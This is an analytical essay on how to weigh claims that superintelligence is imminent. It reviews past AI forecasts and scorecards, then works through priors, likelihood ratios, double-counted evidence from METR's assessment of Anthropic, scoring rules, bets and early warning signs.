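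Progress in METR's time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model in which full coding automation arrives in March 2027. It was only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group published, because that curve contained an error. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were also accurate, such as that AI personal assistants would struggle to catch on while coding agents began to change programmers' work. The group admits that some of these predictions were easy, and one passage described things that were already true when it was published.

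Uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up research, scored lowest, mostly because the group now thinks AI helped less in early 2025 than it had assumed. As a result, its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning. According to a comment on Second Thoughts, the score reflects this correction more than slow growth. In another comment, the AI Futures Project concedes that the grade is arguably too harsh.

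The overall figure of 0.65 also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating. Counting each prediction equally gives a median of 0.84. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Simply stretching the timeline to a pace of 0.65 would shift this transition so that it ran from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group's model, in which computing power and staff grow more slowly, puts it about a year later still. The same simple stretching at 0.84 would put superintelligence in mid-2028.

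By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate of the pace to between 0.7 and 0.9. The scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 will be a harder test. In a typical run of the group's original model, AI can by then complete tasks that take people about three working weeks, with 80% success. METR's November measurements put the best models at roughly one working week, so this prediction will almost certainly fail. The prediction about research speed may prove much more accurate. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI has already made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast.

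*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The three rated on track should not count as successes yet, because that rating is a judgement about the future.

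### The group's changing dates

Members of the AI Futures Project have changed their forecast dates a good deal, first moving them later and then earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, to December 2030, by January 2026, but then started to move earlier. The table gives medians for an Automated Coder, the coding milestone in the group's model.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
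|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November 2026 both moved earlier again, with their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the change in April. METR had released new measurements, and the latest models continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling period from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

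That last change depends more on judgement than the others do. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. His median moved by about a year and a half, so his revised opinion about the threshold may account for roughly a third of that shift, although the group's full model is more complicated than this.

The forecasters had good reason to change their estimates during 2025 and 2026, when a lot of new evidence came in. But the size of the changes shows that no single date from the group deserves much weight. In August, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. That range is more than 40 years wide, and his median had moved by two years since January.

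None of these median dates has arrived yet. Some critics treated the later dates published in January 2026 as an admission that *AI 2027* had been alarmist. If the November forecasts are right, it was a mistake to move the dates later.

### Forecasters who expected too little

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils, by the middle of 2022. The best model scored 50%, which they had not expected until 2025. But they overestimated progress on one benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

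The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger test in 2022, a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters. Its 2025 review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
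| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four. Most of them had earned their reputations on questions about politics and economics, where assuming slow change usually works well. The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so the superforecasters' misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. The error still matters because panels of this kind now give the latest dates for AGI.

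Forecasters seem to have adjusted their expectations since, though not always correctly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey run by the AI Digest, a website about AI trends. The respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of 2025, but it was 81%. They underestimated the earnings of the leading AI companies, expecting only about half the actual amount.

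Some sceptical predictions about specific AI abilities soon failed. In January 2022, Yann LeCun argued that text alone could never teach a language model, even a "GPT-5000", that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on his economics exam, Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn As on five of six such exams before 2029. GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam within about two months.

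These examples are as selective as the usual list of optimists' failed predictions. Sceptics who simply denied that AI would match people by 2025 were right. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the earliest critics, argued that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's original text expecting to find it poor, but judged it largely correct for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus criticized specific methods, while LeCun's example was about what any model trained on text could ever learn.

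### How much a run of failures proves

Chess shows why repeated failed predictions are a poor guide to whether something will eventually happen. Simon expected a computer to be chess champion by 1967, and Darrach's 1970 article predicted that a program would beat the masters in four or five years. Both predictions were too early, but a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

A run of failed predictions does show how much attention a particular forecaster deserves. If somebody says every year that AI will surpass people next year, he will say it whether or not it is true, so hearing it again is no evidence either way. Musk's prediction is close to this, but Christiano's one-in-three estimate isn't, because he had expected much slower progress until recently.

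Many early researchers also thought chess was a quick route to the rest of AI, because a program able to play great chess would reveal the core of human thought. Deep Blue revealed very little about it. Patel's argument from mathematics to AI research has a similar form and could fail in a similar way. His argument is stronger, though, because the models that prove theorems can also write software and run experiments, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

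Good scorekeeping of predictions is rare. Holden Karnofsky looked for systematic evidence on how past futurists had done, and wrote on his blog Cold Takes that the main finding was how hard their record is to judge. One exception is the State of AI Report, an annual review that has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Even this record is hard to interpret without probabilities, because being right 48% of the time is about what we should expect from predictions made with 50% confidence but would show serious overconfidence if they were made with 90%.

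Forecasts of AI test scores have missed in both directions, usually by a few years, and the largest recent misses were too cautious. Forecasts that AI would transform work have more often been much too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they do within five years, or perhaps ten. AI now reads many kinds of scan very well, but hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. Benchmarks of labelled scans don't test the rest of a radiologist's job, which includes talking to patients and other doctors, deciding which scan to order and taking responsibility for the result.

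## How to weigh a claim that superintelligence is imminent

Past predictions about AI have both overestimated and underestimated progress, so the record alone isn't enough to judge a new one. A better method is to state the claim precisely, give it a probability before looking at the latest evidence, and then adjust that probability according to how strongly each new piece of evidence favours the claim.

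### Making the claim testable

A testable claim includes a milestone, a date, a probability and any conditions, and it is clear what would count against it. Alexandr Wang's "Superintelligence is arriving", which Common Dreams quotes, meets none of these requirements. Paul Christiano's one-in-three forecast is much better because it has a date, a condition and a fairly clear milestone (superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government). He also gave Patel a concrete scenario that critics can compare with events.

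A critic can sometimes make a vague claim testable. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticises the prediction as imprecise and lacking intermediate predictions. The post then defines "powerful AI" more exactly and works out what would have to happen before 2027 for the prediction to be likely. People can use such milestones to notice that a prediction is failing well before its deadline.

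A testable version of the claim is that AI far better than the best humans in virtually every intellectual field will exist by the end of 2028, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Each forecaster can assign this a probability. Forecasters who disagree should choose a judge in advance, and the test should include work that can't be graded automatically. If AI agents still needed human help with most day-long research tasks at the end of 2027, the claim would be much less likely to be true, though not yet false.

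### Choosing a starting probability

The starting probability, or prior, often comes from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. Deciding what counts as similar is difficult.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a run of failures into a number. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of at least one success in the next k tries at

k / (n + k + 1)

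Researchers founded AI as a field in 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as a failed try, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2/73 chance, or about 3%, of success in the next two years. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 91% chance of success within ten years, which was far too high.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found severe problems with using Laplace's rule for AGI, which he defined as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that his framework also treats AI development as a sequence of tries. Davidson chose the chance of success on the first try by looking at other technologies, and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

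The table compares several ways of choosing a prior for superintelligence by the end of 2028. The last column shows each prior updated on evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. All figures are illustrative.

| Comparison class | Calculation | Starting probability | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes as large as farming or industry | 2 in about 10,000 years | 0.04% | 0.2% |
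| Other ambitious technologies | Davidson's 8%, spread evenly over 16 years | 1% | 4% |
| Years of AI research | 70 years without success | 3% | 10% |
| Dated predictions of human-level AI | 15 failures out of 15 by 2012 | 6% | 20% |
| Current trends in AI | A judgement about how far they will continue | 20% or more | 50% or more |

One forecaster ends up at 0.2% and another at 50% after seeing the same evidence, so unstated priors may explain much of the public disagreement.

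The best argument for a low prior is that extraordinary events are rare. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that people who expect superintelligence soon are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in human history. The weakness of the lowest figure in the table is that for nearly all of those 10,000 years nobody was trying to build anything like AI, let alone spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

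Failed AI predictions are a closer comparison, but many came from a few enthusiastic people, and they mostly concerned periods much longer than two years. A more recent tally, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct. However, the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so 20% isn't a base rate for AI forecasts in general.

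Comparisons with other technologies avoid this problem but rely heavily on judgement. In the comments on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one reader called Davidson's framework "useless" because nobody can say what the first try at AGI was, or how likely it was to succeed. Another replied that the model's result depends mainly on the first-try probability and the comparison classes behind it. That reply defends the mathematics, but it also means anyone who rejects Davidson's comparisons has little reason to accept his 8%.

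A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued for a higher prior. If the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive grows exponentially until it arrives, about half of them live during the last doubling before it. The argument is ingenious, but people could have made it during earlier AI booms, when interest was also growing quickly and AGI was decades away.

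People who start from current trends argue that AI's own recent progress is more relevant than the history of other technologies. That is reasonable, but a trend can continue without reaching superintelligence. For example, AI could reach a time horizon of a working year, meaning it can complete tasks that take a person that long, without being superintelligent. Starting from trends also risks double counting, because a forecaster who has used METR's time horizons to set her prior can't then use the same measurements as new evidence.

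The examples below start from 5%, which is close to what the record of dated predictions suggests.

### Updating on the evidence

The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule says that

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

so a report that is four times as likely if the claim is true changes the odds to 4 to 19, which is a probability of about 17%.

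If three such reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. The odds become 64 to 19, a probability of about 77%. But if all three rest on the same data and add nothing to it, then given that data, the second and third reports are equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so their likelihood ratios are one and the estimate stays near 17%.

Real reports usually overlap only partly, so the ratio for each should reflect how much it adds to what the forecaster has already counted. If the second report deserves a ratio of 1.5 and the third 1.2, the three together give about 27%.

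A ratio of four could mean an 80% chance of seeing the report if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A forecaster with those numbers would have to lower her estimate from 5% to about 1.3% if the report came out the other way. So if she would have ignored a METR finding of no acceleration, she can't consistently go from 5% to 17% when METR does find acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli, who largely confirmed METR's findings at first, criticizes this kind of imbalance in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), calling people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric".

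### Many forecasts from one report

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates earlier within about two weeks of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues name the assessment as their biggest source of evidence, and Christiano, Patel and Cotra also used it.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concluded that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR wrote it during the same assessment, using the same access to the company. The news coverage overlapped as well. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* has almost the same headline as articles from Scripps News and ETV Bharat, apparently because all three ran one agency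 story.

Someone who treated METR's two documents and three of the revised forecasts as five independent reports, each with a ratio of four, would raise their probability from 5% to 98%. Nearly all of that increase would come from counting the same investigation five times.

The revised forecasts still provide some evidence, because the forecasters could have found a mistake in METR's reasoning and didn't. But the forecasters influence one another. Mother Jones describes them as a small world, noting that Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Christiano. Christiano's forecast also draws on AI's results in mathematics, which METR's assessment doesn't cover in detail, so it adds more evidence than a forecast based on that assessment alone.

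Redactions make the report weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the hidden evidence is poor and that, if it is, METR had a 50% chance of reporting a doubling whether or not superintelligence was near. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to about 2.6, and the reader's estimate rises from 5% to 12% instead of 17%. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so some discount is reasonable even for readers who trust METR completely.

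The right ratio also depends on what the reader already believed. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A reader who believed that estimate should have changed her mind then, so METR's outside confirmation in November gave her little reason to do so again. Readers who had dismissed the estimate as marketing learned more from it.

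Tadepalli's more basic objection is that METR's evidence concerns only part of the claim. METR studied whether AI is speeding up AI research, not whether an AI that is superhuman at research would soon become superhuman at everything else. People with long timelines often accept the speedup but doubt that superhuman ability would spread so quickly to other fields, because AI may need data from those fields that it can't collect quickly.

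This can be written as

P(superintelligence) = P(SAR) × P(superintelligence | SAR)

where both events have to happen by the end of 2028, and the formula assumes that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has to come first. Suppose a reader puts the first factor at 20% and the second at 25%, which gives 5%. If METR's report persuades her that SAR has a 50% chance, her estimate for superintelligence rises to 12.5%. Even if she became certain of SAR, it would rise only to 25%. Somebody who puts the second factor at 80% would instead go from 16% to 40% on the same evidence. An earlier SAR also leaves more time for the second step, so the second factor should rise a little too. This link is probably the most important disagreement between the two sides, and METR's report says almost nothing about it.

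Some evidence from the same months points the other way. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each of Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. He doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli takes this to imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But answers to hypothetical questions about staffing may be no more reliable than answers to polls about productivity, and OpenAI's experience may differ from Anthropic's.

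Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose latest Gemini models have caught up with rivals on public benchmarks. Its published figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI-driven research already gave the leading companies a large and growing advantage, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on models it hasn't released.

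The table puts these considerations together. The ratios are only illustrative, and each one allows for overlap with the rows above it.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | none | 5% |
| METR's assessment, discounted for redactions | 2.6 | 12% |
| METR's review of the August risk report | 1.1 | 13% |
| Forecasts revised because of METR's assessment | 1.2 | 15% |
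| AI's results in mathematics | 1.5 | 21% |
| Data on real work at OpenAI and Google, and DeepMind's recovery | 0.6 | 14% |

The ratios here multiply to about 3. Another reader could defend quite different ratios, but to get from 5% to over 50% with the same five pieces of evidence, she would need ratios that multiply to more than 19. People who now think superintelligence by 2028 is more likely than not must therefore have started well above 5%, found the evidence much stronger than this, or counted some of it more than once.

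### Trusting a model or deferring to others

A forecaster can reason from her own model of what causes AI progress, or she can defer to base rates, panels or markets.

The best argument for using a causal model is that base rates reflect a change in how something works only after it has happened. If AI has begun to speed up AI research, the history of research done by people is a poor guide to what comes next. A forecaster can also use a causal model to work out which new facts should change her mind. Williams, who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, thinks that people who expect rapid progress have forecast AI's capabilities better than many of their critics have. He cites the superforecasters' misjudgement of AI's progress in mathematics and a scenario for the years to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which has held up surprisingly well.

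The best argument for deference is that a detailed model can be wrong in ways its builders can't see. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that its timelines had hardly changed and that it felt "somewhat more confident" because its modelling and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, METR's assessment contradicted the group's model. The group shortened its timelines in response, but its model may be just as wrong in the other direction. Long chains of reasoning are also fragile. If an argument has six steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all six hold is only about 26%, though the conclusion could still come true in another way.

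Deferring still requires deciding whom to defer to. Hanania observes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect utopia or catastrophe listen to people in the industry. Each group can defer to a source that already agrees with it. A forecaster can guard against this by choosing her authorities before reading their answers.

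AI forecasters may become another option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts still think they trail the best human forecasters on these. This is a serious limitation because many superintelligence forecasts depend on whether anyone slows development.

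A base rate or a panel's forecast is a good prior because it limits how much one clever argument can change the estimate. A causal model is better for choosing likelihood ratios, because base rates don't show whether, for example, a shortage of experiment compute would prevent a speed-up from lasting. Someone who starts from a panel's forecast should update only on evidence that appeared after the panel answered, which for the Forecasting Research Institute's survey means after May 2026.

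### Scores, bets and early signs

A scoring rule grades a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

According to Patel, Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The table uses 55% for Kokotajlo's estimate.

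| Forecaster | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Erdil, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q, so she gains nothing by exaggerating in either direction. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also honest in this sense but punishes extreme confidence more. Someone who gave superintelligence 1% would score 4.6 if it arrived, compared with 0.7 for someone who gave it 50%.

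But one event is too little evidence to show who forecasts well. Even if Erdil's 20% were exactly right, he would get the worse score one time in five. Comparing forecasters therefore requires many short-term questions with clear answers. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than those who expected it later. Benchmark results can therefore test part of the reasoning behind a timeline, but not all of it, because someone may expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think other obstacles will delay human-level AI.

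A public record of when and why someone changed their mind is also useful. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author explains that two coding models significantly beat his expectations. That alone was only a small reason to revise his view, since some models are bound to do unusually well. When the two models' successors beat his expectations again, he concluded that he had been underestimating the pace of progress.

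Bets make insincerity expensive, but they work badly for superintelligence. A person who expects to be dead or living in utopia by 2029 has no use for winnings paid then. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose he gives a believer $1,000 now, and she repays a larger sum at the end of 2028 only if superintelligence hasn't arrived. Ignoring interest, she should accept any repayment up to

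$1,000 / (1 − p)

where p is her probability of superintelligence by then. That is $2,000 if she believes 50%, but only about $1,111 if she believes 10%.

Instead of betting, she could borrow the same $1,000 from a bank at 8% interest and repay about $1,166 after two years. If she thinks debts won't matter after superintelligence, the loan is a better deal than promising $2,000, so her refusal to bet doesn't prove that she is insincere. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post about *AI 2027* offers to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. He argues that believers should take cheap bank loans until further ones stop being worthwhile, and then take his bet as well. That is correct in theory, but few people want to borrow to their limit because of a forecast, and the sceptic has to trust the believer to repay.

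Early signs are more practical because no one has to wait until 2029 to check them. The table lists four that could be checked during 2027. The thresholds are judgement calls, and critics should argue about them before the results come in.

| Sign | Late 2026 | Points towards superintelligence by 2028 | Points away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of real research task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time | Roughly 16 minutes | Several hours | Under 30 minutes |
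| Anthropic's pace of progress, as outsiders measure it | About twice the old pace | Three or four times | Twice or less |
| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | About 3.6 months | Clearly shorter with each new model | Back to seven months |
| AI-designed evaluations, which have no simple answer | None useful, in METR's judgement | Most useful | Still none |

The third sign comes from a discussion of the April forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues. When asked what would change their minds, one of them said that clear evidence of a faster-than-exponential trend would point to much shorter timelines. The first sign addresses Naam's objection that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. His objection would look much weaker if those agents reached several hours in 2027, and considerably stronger if they stayed below half an hour while benchmark scores kept rising.

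### Acting before the question is settled

People often argue as if they had to believe in imminent superintelligence before doing anything about it. A 10% chance can be enough if the possible loss is large and preparation is cheap. A simple rule is to take a measure when

p × S > C

where p is the chance of imminent superintelligence, S is the loss that the measure would prevent if it arrived, and C is the measure's cost. Suppose that superintelligence arriving before anyone was ready would cause $10 trillion of damage on average. A $10 billion programme that prevented a tenth of it would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%. A pause that cost $500 billion and prevented half of it would need a probability above 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone at 10% can consistently support better security and outside inspections while being unsure about a pause.

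The rule becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous, because anyone can then justify almost any expense by imagining a worse disaster. A 10% estimate based on identifiable evidence is very different from a one-in-a-billion possibility that nobody can rule out.

Williams accepts this kind of reasoning even though he doubts the predictions. He writes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so the possibility of imminent superintelligence should weigh heavily on collective decisions. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether an intelligence explosion before 2029 is probable, but both think society needs a workable plan.

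A plan for superintelligence has to work whether it arrives early or late. Mowshowitz argues against both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that depend on everything happening in 2027, with no fallback. A safety organisation that spent its whole budget in 2027 would have nothing left if the critical period came in 2031. Someone who stopped saving for retirement because of a 10% chance that superintelligence is imminent would be worse off in the other 90% of cases. Protecting AI models from theft and building the ability to inspect AI companies are useful on either timetable.

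Christiano makes a related case for slowing down immediately. He thinks companies and governments don't yet have the security, governance and risk management to stop safely at the critical moment, so they need time to build them. His argument can hold even if superintelligence is less likely than not, but it assumes that a slowdown would produce those safeguards and that less careful competitors wouldn't use the time to catch up.

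False alarms also do harm. A pause could delay medical treatments and other benefits, and rules written in a hurry may protect large companies from smaller rivals. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the stakes of too much regulation "minuscule" compared with those of too little. She also thinks that if people stopped developing AI, they would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting, because they wouldn't forget such a valuable technology. Her argument is persuasive to someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely and that stopping would prevent it. If catastrophe were much less likely, or if a pause in one country only moved development to another, the harms of regulation would matter much more. Governments can limit those harms by preferring measures that are easy to reverse and by having each one expire on a set date unless renewed.

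Warnings that don't come true can also make people ignore later ones. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 thinks it probably won't, so she should lose little credibility if it doesn't. Someone who told the public it was certain would deserve to lose credibility, and might also make people trust more careful forecasters less.
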